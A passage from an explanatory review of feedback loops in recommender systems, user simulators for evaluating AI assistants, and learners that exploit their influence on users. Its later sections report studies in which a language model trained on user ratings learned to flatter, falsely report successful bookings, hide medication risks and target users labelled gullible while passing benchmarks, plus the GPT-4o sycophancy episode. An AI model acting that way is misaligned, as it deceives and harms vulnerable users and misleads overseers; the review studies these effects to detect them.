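When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity seen under the ideal recommender. When they were trained repeatedly, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the excess grew over time without a matching gain in the value users received. Users who lost the most value relative to the ideal recommender also tended to have the most excess similarity.

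Comparing the two set-ups doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the frozen models also had 50 start-up steps instead of ten and could recommend only items that existed when they were trained. As users worked through those items, they increasingly had to choose new ones, which may be why their choices diverged again.

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, found a larger problem when they tried to replicate the result. They had assumed that the original study paired users with similar true preferences, but Chaney and colleagues had paired them using the recommender's estimates of those preferences, which change each time it retrains. The two versions of the code differed by one line. Users of matrix factorisation and attribute-based recommendation were less alike than users of the ideal recommender when paired by true preferences, but more alike when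 paired by the recommender's estimates, as in the original study.

In an invented example, the same choices can support both conclusions. Ann and Bob like jazz, while Cy and Dee like folk. A recommender wrongly groups Ann with Cy and Bob with Dee. It gives each group its own list, which both members follow completely.

| Pairs compared | Overlap with this recommender | Overlap with ideal lists | Difference |
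|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the recommender considers similar | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Pairs with similar true tastes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All six possible pairs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Pairing users by the recommender's estimates of their taste selects people who get similar lists from it, so this method tends to find excess similarity. Pairing them by true taste selects people an ideal recommender would treat alike, so any mistake by the real one looks like added variety. Neither measure shows whether the population as a whole has become more uniform.

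Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random, which comes closer to answering that question. All the recommenders except the random one still made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the popularity ranking had the largest effect. The critique of the pairing rule doesn't apply to this result. But a comparison with the ideal recommender can't show that feedback caused it, because matrix factorisation simplifies people's tastes even when its training data are unbiased.

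### Separating feedback from the model's other errors

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, used the control that retrains on random data. They define the effect of feedback on any measure M, such as accuracy or similarity, as

M(model trained on responses to its own recommendations) − M(same model trained on responses to random items).

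They also tested a correction called CAFL (causal adjustment for feedback loops). It applies inverse-propensity weighting to the training data, so that ratings of items the recommender was unlikely to display count for more. The weighting fails if a system never recommends the same film twice, because a film's probability of being shown drops to zero after the first time. In that case, CAFL uses the rating from when the film was shown.

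Krauth and colleagues ran matrix factorisation in two simulated environments, one based on Chaney and colleagues' design and the other fitted to MovieLens film ratings. The correction made predictions more accurate in both, but training on random data usually made them more accurate still.

Feedback had opposite effects on similarity in the two environments. In the MovieLens environment, the model that learned from its own recommendations gave users more similar lists than the model trained on random data, and CAFL reduced the similarity. The environment based on Chaney and colleagues was first used to argue that feedback makes users more alike, but there the model that learned from its own recommendations gave users less similar lists than the model trained on random data, and correcting for feedback raised the similarity.

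Krauth and colleagues compared the items recommended to users, across all pairs of users, while Chaney and colleagues compared the items users had taken. The model trained on random data also effectively saw more data, which can affect how similar its lists are. Krauth and colleagues conclude that a model's built-in simplifications and the amount of data can affect similarity more than feedback does.

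CAFL also corrects only for feedback's effect on which ratings enter the training data. It assumes that a user would respond to an item the same way whenever it appeared, and that recommending one item doesn't affect the ratings of others at that step. If recommendations change people's tastes, the weights remove the bias in which responses the system collects, but they don't correct for the change in the responses themselves. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding time to the preference model to handle changing tastes, but their main experiments don't test this.

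### Diversity in a simulated shop

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli et al., 2025) simulates an online shop using about a million purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories. It uses the first six months of data to set up the recommenders and the user model, then simulates two years of shopping with monthly retraining. For each purchase, a simulated shopper picks from the recommender's list of 20 categories with probability η, the adoption rate. Otherwise the shopper chooses independently from a mixture of popular categories, past purchases and unfamiliar categories. The paper tests seven recommenders at adoption rates from 0 to 1. The run at η = 0 is the baseline for the feedback effect because the recommendations never reach the shoppers.

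As adoption rose, individual shoppers divided their purchases more evenly between categories, while the shop's total sales generally became more concentrated. Both changes were measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one category. The average individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, with the smallest drop for LightGCN and the largest for NeuMF. The diversity of total sales fell most with LightGCN, by 28%. Only with NeuMF was it about the same at full adoption as with no recommendations.

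Individual diversity can rise while collective diversity falls if many people start buying more of the same product. Suppose four shoppers each buy a different favourite nine times and vitamins once. After a recommender promotes vitamins, each buys the favourite five times and vitamins five times. Every shopper's Gini coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0. But total sales change from 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4 to 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20, so the collective coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

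The coefficient used to measure "individual diversity" includes only the categories that a shopper has bought. Someone who buys only bread and milk, in equal amounts, has a coefficient of 0 and counts as perfectly diverse. The result therefore shows more even purchasing, but doesn't establish that shoppers explored a wider range of categories.

Similarity between shoppers rose by as much as 110% with LightGCN but fell by up to 33% with NeuMF. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and sales of everything else stopped.

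The comparison with η = 0 measures the total effect of the recommendations. Part of this effect would occur even if the system never learned from the resulting purchases, because people who follow a list of bestsellers concentrate sales immediately. A run with a frozen recommender would separate this part from the effect of retraining. Barlacchi and colleagues plan to study how the frequency of retraining affects the results. They note that Lee and Hosanagar (2018) found higher individual diversity and lower collective diversity in experiments on a real retail platform. This supports the direction of the simulated result, but not the size of the effects or how they would develop over two years.

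### How the assumed users shape the result

The simulated users' choice rule partly determines how much influence a recommender can have. In the simulation of Chaney and colleagues, the recommender affects choices through an item's place in the list. If place made no difference, users would pick the same items whatever the recommender did, and no effect on similarity could appear, whereas if users always took the first item, the recommender would determine every choice. The exponent of −0.8 approximates observed click rates, and Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for alternatives, but a simulation of this kind has to assume something about how place affects choice.

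At an adoption rate of 1, shoppers in the simulated shop always buy from the recommended list, and the recommender's own scores determine how likely they are to buy each item on it. The shoppers' tastes then affect only the data from before the simulation, and the system retrains on purchases it has effectively made for them. The adoption rate also stays the same however bad the list is, whereas real shoppers could start to ignore a bad list. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated shoppers have no price sensitivity, brand loyalty or desire for novelty.

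Different assumptions about users can also lead to different explanations of the same phenomenon. Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulation studies of "filter bubbles", in which people encounter an ever narrower range of content. Two of the studies, including that of Chaney and colleagues, modelled users without behavioural bias and attributed the narrowing to the algorithm. The other two modelled users who came to like whatever they had already consumed, or who avoided risk and generalised from one item to similar ones. These studies attributed the narrowing to the users and found that a recommender could change its speed or even prevent it. But the studies also defined narrowing differently, some comparing a user with the same user earlier and others comparing users with each other, so we can't tell whether the choice of user model caused the disagreement.

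One of these simulations, by Aridor and colleagues, used both kinds of measure. In it, recommendations kept individual users from narrowing their range but made users more alike, much as in the simulated shop.

A simulation with simple users can still show that a mechanism is possible. Winecoff and colleagues give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a single preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. Predicting the effect of a particular change requires a closer match to reality. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a physical model of San Francisco Bay to predict the effects of a proposed dam, and calibrated its water flows with measurements from the bay. Most recommender simulations are more like Schelling's model than the bay model, so they provide better evidence that feedback can have an effect than that it has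 that effect on a given platform.

### Coding assistants with a simulated programmer

Static coding benchmarks give a model a complete problem and score its first answer, but programmers often start with a vague request and then correct the result. *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) converted three such benchmarks, APPS, LiveCodeBench and ClassEval, into conversations to see whether the change in format affects how models compare.

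Pan and colleagues shortened each problem to one sentence, which usually left out details needed to solve it. The code model wrote a solution, and a simulated user, played by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commented on it. The simulated user had the full problem and a correct solution but was told not to give the solution away. The exchange ended after five rounds, or earlier if the code passed all the tests. They tried four kinds of feedback: a paragraph, a sentence, suggested changes to the code, and a rewritten request. As a control, each model criticised its own work for five rounds, with only the short problem and no simulated user.

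The average share of tests passed, across ten code models, was:

| Setting | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, full problem | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Short problem, self-criticism | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Paragraph | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Sentence | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Code changes | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Rewritten request | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |

Feedback usually recovered most of the performance lost by shortening the problem, and on APPS and ClassEval, models sometimes did better with feedback than with the full problem. Rewritten requests worked badly on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are too recent to be in most models' training data. Pan and colleagues suggest that on the older benchmarks, models sometimes recognised the original problem from the rewritten request. If so, the interactive score partly reflects memory.

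The models' rankings also changed. On LiveCodeBench some moved four places, although the strongest models generally stayed near the top. Pan and colleagues say the rankings often changed greatly, but their distance measure shows more moderate changes. With suggested code changes, models moved one to two places on average, compared with 3.3 for ten models in random order. LiveCodeBench had the largest changes and the fewest problems (70), so some swaps between similar models could be due to chance.

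The two tests differ in more than the interaction. The static test gives a model one attempt at a complete problem, while the interactive test gives it several attempts at an incomplete one, with help from a user who knows the answer. Self-criticism also allows several attempts at the incomplete problem, so the improvement over it comes from the simulated user. But that user both supplies missing information and responds to the model's particular mistakes, and the improvement combines the two effects. Giving every model the same prewritten clarifications, whatever code it had produced, would separate them.

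Pan and colleagues also checked whether the feedback correctly identified the code as right or wrong. It did in 77% to 96% of cases, depending on the benchmark and type of feedback, and models often improved even after incorrect feedback. This check measures the simulated user's accuracy, but a real programmer who doesn't already have a solution might give less accurate feedback, and the assistant would still have to work with that person.

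### Simulated customers and real ones

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated user with people and kept the assistant the same. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles customer requests, such as returning an order, by consulting store policies and changing a database. A conversation succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and the assistant has given the customer the required information.

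Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each carried out four of 18 retail tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and user, and chose three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. They measured the simulator's calibration error as

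error = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations.

American participants succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The simulator underestimated success on the hardest tasks, which had a success rate of 0% in simulation but 30.8% with people. It overestimated success on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, which people completed 39% of the time.

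The error on the hardest tasks is probably smaller than it appears. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the lowest group would have succeeded if the researchers had run the simulation again. Such chance failures can't easily explain the error at 60%. The average success rate over all 115 retail tasks was 67.8% with GPT-4o as the user, so repeating the simulation would more likely have raised that group's score than lowered it. However, each group contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could greatly affect the result.

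The results also varied by speaker group, and the table shows speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and African American Vernacular English (AAVE) separately.

| Group | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
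| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The SAE group consisted of white participants and the AAVE group of Black participants, so the difference can't be attributed to dialect alone. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, compared with about 40 in the others. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Differences in calibration error should also be interpreted cautiously, because the error adds up absolute differences and random variation can't cancel out. With 40 people completing four tasks each, even a perfect simulator would have an error of around 5 points.

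Changing the simulator also changed the assistant's score. The same assistant had a success rate of 67.0% over all the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched to a newer simulator between two tests could mistake the higher score for an improvement in the assistant.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 participants with 31 simulators on all 165 retail and airline tasks, using an assistant based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants covered the full set of tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other.

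People succeeded in 63.6% of conversations. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave higher rates, up to 77.8%. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation gave lower rates than people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to difficulty following the task instructions.

The simulated users also wrote longer, more polite messages than people did. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators tended to supply order numbers and other details at once, and they rarely complained when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that these habits make the assistant's job easier and inflate its success rate.

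That explanation is plausible, but making a simulator's style more human doesn't necessarily correct its success rates. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings. Some features of its messages became more human, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants to rate the conversations. When GPT-5.1 rated the assistant in their place, it gave much higher ratings for human-likeness and higher ratings for willingness to use the assistant again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion. The participants' ratings also often differed from the benchmark's automatic score. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A simulator could therefore reproduce the benchmark's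 success rates perfectly and still estimate customer satisfaction poorly.

### Validating a user simulator

The most direct way to check a simulator is to compare its messages with what people write. Zhou and colleagues compare how often each type of behaviour occurs, with the score 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H), where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The rates are averages over all users, so a simulator could score 100 while being polite in the wrong situations. A stricter check would give the simulator the start of a real conversation and compare its next message with the person's. Seshadri and colleagues cite Lu and others (2025), who did something similar with online shopping sessions and found that simulated users often took different steps from real ones.

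Matching people's success rates is a separate requirement from behaving like them. In Zhou and colleagues' main results, GPT-4o has the lowest calibration error, at 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. Yet its communication style scores only 31.5 for similarity to people, while groups of people score 87.4 against each other. GPT-5.1 reacts to errors more like a person than any other simulator in those results, but its calibration error is 17.2 points. Zhou and colleagues introduce the User-Sim Index, which averages four behaviour scores with scores for success rates and ratings. The best simulator scores 76.0 and people score 92.7, but a simulator can do well on some components and poorly on others, so the average doesn't show whether it is suitable for a particular purpose.

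Developers mostly use simulators to choose between assistants, including new ones, so a simulator needs to predict how people will respond to an assistant they haven't tried. Suppose people succeed 64% of the time with assistant A and 70% with assistant B, while the simulator gives 74% and 80%. Its success rates are wrong, but it correctly predicts a gain of 6 points. Another simulator might match people exactly on A but predict 72% for assistant C, when people reach only 58% because C asks so many questions that they give up. Checking the simulators on A alone would favour the second one, even though it wrongly ranks C above A.

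In performative prediction terms, a user simulator is a guess at the distribution map, and data from people who used one assistant test that guess only for that assistant. Both 2026 studies compare behaviour and success rates, but the people in each study used only one assistant, so neither tests whether a simulator predicts how people respond to another. Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second assistant, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators ranked largely the same, but this doesn't show how people would have responded to that assistant.

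Researchers would test such predictions by recording a simulator's forecasts for a new assistant before any participant uses it, then comparing them with the results. Zhou and colleagues recommend a practical version in which developers compare many assistants in simulation, ask people to complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the assistants rank in the same order. They also advise tuning a simulator on one set of human conversations and evaluating it on another.

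Even this would cover only short-term responses. The participants in both studies played customers with assigned goals and had no order of their own at stake. They had only a few conversations with the assistant, so the studies can't show how people change their requests, or stop using the assistant, after months of experience. Recommender simulations cover long periods, but their long-term behaviour comes from the assumed choice rule. Barlacchi and colleagues call for experiments or long-term observations to check theirs.

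## Experiments on whether a learner exploits its influence

A recommender can make its users' tastes more alike simply because people choose from the lists it gives them. Its training may also reward it for doing so, if users with similar tastes are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner responds to such a reward. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for model-induced shift, which they stress can be welcome. A collision alarm that works makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen. But a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by driving away readers who are hard to predict, an outcome its developers did not intend.

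### Incentives that training leaves unused

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is hidden if training would not lead the learner to that behaviour even with unlimited data and capacity. "Incentive" here describes scores and training methods and doesn't imply that the learner has intentions.

Ordinary one-step training often hides the incentive to change the environment. For example, the video service's forecast of viewing time moves past its optimum of 18 towards 20 because each round of retraining does not account for steering, which is the new model's effect on the next data.

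Now suppose the service runs many copies in separate markets, and regularly deletes those with the highest error and duplicates those with the lowest to replace them. A copy whose slow updates keep it near 18 has a lower error than one at 20, so it spreads. The loss function hasn't changed, but selection between copies favours steering. A longer horizon can have the same effect. A reinforcement learner that maximises total clicks over a year is rewarded for any early change in users that produces more clicks later.

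### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments to find out which training methods lead a learner to act on the hidden incentive. In a complex environment, a learner might ignore the incentive because exploiting it is too difficult, so a good result would be hard to interpret.

The first test is a prediction problem with two random targets, both with mean 0. The first target has variance 1. The second has variance σ², or 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the first target was above 0.5. Predicting 0 for both targets minimizes error in the current round, and doing so every round gives an expected total squared error of 1 + σ² per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first target adds about 0.25 to its expected error but makes the second target perfectly predictable from the next round on, for a total of about 1.25. With σ² = 1, deliberately predicting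 the first target badly would therefore cut the learner's total error from 2 to about 1.25 per round.

Gradient descent doesn't find this trick because the slope it follows doesn't include the lower variance in the next round. For a prediction ŷ of the first target, the average slope of the squared error is 2ŷ, which always pushes the prediction back towards 0.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

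| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is unwanted because it means giving up some reward now for a better environment later. A learner fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

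### What an outer loop changes

The basic learners almost always passed. These were gradient descent in the first test and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in the second. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning that trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed both tests, although each learner still updated only on the current round. Failures were more common when replacements were more frequent.

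Learners could fail even when they were replaced after every step, although selection then has no longer a time horizon than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection is also affected by a correlation between a learner's successive moves. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it receives the benefit of that earlier move and looks better than a habitual defector.

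They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that maximised the sum of rewards produced cooperation only when the sum covered more than one step. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward for each move. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But when a learner mostly repeats its previous move, the averages are closer to −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so cooperation can look as good or better. Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers started it with one low reward already recorded for defecting and cooperation as the previous move. Otherwise it always learned to defect. The result therefore shows that a one-step objective does not guarantee defection, but it does not show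 that Q-learning commonly fails to defect.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next round for the next learner in that copy instead of itself, so selection no longer favours cooperation. This brought the results of both tests close to those without meta-learning, although small populations with replacement at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

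Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increases that user type's interest in the topic, and users who like the top article become more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies diverge, so a recommender that fits one group of users no longer fits another.

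The recommender without meta-learning also changed its readers, since any recommender does so in the simulation. Only the additional shift with meta-learning is evidence that selection exploited the incentive. The researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy to separate this additional shift from the effect of better prediction. Population-based training was associated with more shift above 60% accuracy but less at low accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because a more uniform readership raises accuracy. The main pattern also depended on the assumption that the mix of readers changes faster than their interests.

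### Estimating preferences under another policy

A developer can't rerun history to find out what users would have liked under a different recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning a model of users from logs and using it to estimate those preferences before deployment.

Their network estimates a user's current preferences from the lists the user has seen and the items the user chose. A fixed formula converts these preferences into the probability of each choice from the next list, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities match real choices. To forecast a new recommender's effect, they generate a list from it, sample a simulated choice, add both to the history and repeat. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of preferences.

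This forecast starts with users whom the old recommender has already influenced. To predict what their preferences would have been under another policy from the start, a second network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices, and a third simulates the other policy starting from those estimates.

Carroll and colleagues compare the resulting preferences with two "safe" alternatives. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. If x is the item chosen under the new policy and u is a vector of preferences, the engagement value of the item is their product, xᵀu. The distance from a safe path is

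D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜ(safe)].

D is large when users enjoy items that they would not have enjoyed had their preferences followed the safe path.

The experiment used simulated users because nobody can observe real preferences directly. Each simulated preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130°. Users choose more predictably when their preferences point in some directions than in others, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting their preferences. The table gives total engagement per user, followed by the value of the same chosen items under each safe set of preferences.

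| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The one-step recommender moved users away from their initial preferences as a side effect. The long-horizon recommender moved them much further and increased engagement by 31%, but the items it led them to choose had slightly negative value under their original tastes. Penalising both distances during training kept preferences closer to the safe paths. It also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, although Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement from penalisation slight. Part of the improvement in the last two columns is expected because the penalised recommenders were trained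 on those scores.

These figures use the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers instead trained the long-horizon recommenders on the learned user model, the true sum of the three scores was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, while the learned model estimated 7.17 and 15.15. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but gave the harmful one about twice its true score. One likely reason is that this recommender pushed users into states that were rare in the logs. The method also requires a formula for how preferences become choices. With real users, a model that uses the wrong formula could predict clicks well even if its estimates of their preferences were wrong.

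### The lack of a neutral baseline

Carroll and colleagues question their own measure because people's preferences change all the time, and it is unclear what a "natural" change would be. Their ideal is how a person's preferences would develop if the person could access and consider all content. No such person exists, so they approximate this ideal with the random feed, which at least removes the recommender's own choices.

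A random feed still influences people. In the simulation, it moved users towards the opposite region from the one the trained recommenders favoured. On a real platform, it would also reflect whatever creators upload most.

They reply that the safe paths don't need to be ideal, because a large distance is only a reason to investigate, and combining several baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. They accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the measure will penalise some harmless recommenders. They add that ordinary engagement scores aren't neutral either, because those scores don't penalise changes in preferences at all. This is a good defence of the measure as a warning sign, but it is less convincing when the same baseline becomes a training target, because the choice of baseline then helps determine what people come to like.

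Hiding the incentive, as Krueger and colleagues propose, avoids the need for a baseline. A recommender that has no incentive to change its users' minds also has no incentive to stop a good argument from changing them. But the one-step recommender of Carroll and colleagues still changed its users' preferences, so a developer who hides the incentive has to either accept such side effects or measure them against a baseline.

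### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings is in a similar position to the recommender. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025). In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated.

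The original model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases, but within a few rounds it produced seriously harmful replies. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, agreed with extreme political views, and told customers a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error.

Not all of these replies change the user. A user who already wants to take a drug may rate agreement highly, so flawed ratings are enough to explain the model's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly proposes that imperfect human feedback trains models to put agreement ahead of accuracy. In another set of conversations, the user was undecided, for example about skipping a dose of medicine. In the simulation, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the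 risks, and more users took the action. This is a clearer case of exploiting influence, because the higher ratings depended on what the model had persuaded users to do.

The model still learned the harmful behavior when only 2% of users rewarded it. Its input included a description of each user, and it behaved badly with those described as gullible while giving the others appropriate advice. In one pair of conversations, a chef sent the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model suggested exploring the causes of his anger when his description included "independent", but told him to assert his dominance when it included "gullible". Such labels make vulnerable users easy to identify. In follow-up tests where half of the users were vulnerable, the model could often learn to target them from subtler cues, though somewhat less reliably.

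Standard benchmarks largely missed this. On one sycophancy test, where a higher score is worse, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% vulnerable users. Even a benchmark that sampled users at random would include only about 20 vulnerable users per 1,000 conversations, and one without the descriptions would include none of the cues. Williams and colleagues also mixed standard safety data into the training, which lowered the benchmark score to 0.06 but did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy conversations.

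Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped claiming false success and began talking users out of booking. It advised one user who worried about subtitles at a film festival to try a shorter film first, and did not mention the error.

Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. The experiments show that the training method can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it.

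Evidence from real users exists for engagement but not for manipulation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using ratings by paid annotators and data from users' conversations. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

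Version 12 was the exception. A reward model, which predicts the replies people will prefer, scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. In its A/B test, the number of people who engaged barely changed, and how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testers, the reward model had scored it higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

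This development process is itself an outer loop, in which people keep the versions that increase engagement. A version could succeed by serving users better or by making them more dependent on the chatbot, and a week of engagement data isn't enough to tell which.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

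According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fixed tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and none of the required tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

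OpenAI's A/B tests were coupled tests with real people, but coupling alone did not reveal the model's flattery. The tests track ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns, and the update's training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that wins approval through flattery does well on both the tests and the reward. Meta's test caught version 12 because that version did poorly on engagement, which the test measured. To catch flattery, a test needs a measure that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the model corrects a user's false claim.

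OpenAI's early assessment of the cause was that several changes, including the new reward from ratings, may have combined to weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Isolating the effect of the ratings reward would require training the same update without it and comparing the two versions, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

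This case shows that a model can have good offline scores and a favourable A/B test and still behave unacceptably. A single case can't show how often such tests fail, and this one doesn't show that the model changed its users, since they may have rated flattery highly from the start. The evidence comes from the company's own account, which gives no figures for the tests.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help if users come to dislike flattery over time. But the recommender experiments suggest that a model trained for long-term satisfaction could also succeed by making its users easier to satisfy.

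### Components that keep learning in use

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because its weights were fixed between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights changed during use. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some users object to its refusals and say, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may refuse less and less, until the original test results no longer describe its behavior. These updates could also overwrite its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

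The essay argues from hypothetical scenarios, not measurements, and notes that this kind of learning had not reached frontier models at scale. It treats memory separately because stored notes leave the weights unchanged. This distinction matters less to an evaluator. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the same weights gave the chef opposite advice because the stored description had changed. OpenAI also found that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. A test with an empty memory can therefore miss behaviour that appears after months of use, even if the weights are frozen.

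When the weights change, a test result applies only to the version tested. The initiative suggests keeping logs of what the model learns, setting a limit on how far it may drift from the tested version, and repeating the evaluation when it exceeds that limit. A model that learns from every conversation can also learn from being tested, which evaluators can avoid by testing a copy with learning switched off.

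The choice of reference version also matters. Suppose an assistant initially refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and this rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a day. Evaluators test it every week with 500 new requests. The first weekly drop is 1.4 points with a standard error of about 1 point, so it could easily be chance, and evaluators who compare each week only with the one before might never detect the decline. After four weeks, the drop from the original version is 5.6 points with a standard error of about 1.3, which is very unlikely to be chance.

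The assistant may still drift from the tested version because it changed its users and then learned from their new behaviour, or because the users changed for other reasons. Evaluators can measure the effect of the updates by giving the assistant and a frozen copy the same requests, but this comparison doesn't show why users' requests have changed. Before deployment, evaluators can also test the learning procedure instead of a particular set of weights, as Krueger and colleagues did with their unit tests. A procedure that fails in such a simple environment needs closer examination, but passing doesn't rule out that the procedure will respond to an incentive missing from the test.

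## Detecting feedback by randomising outputs

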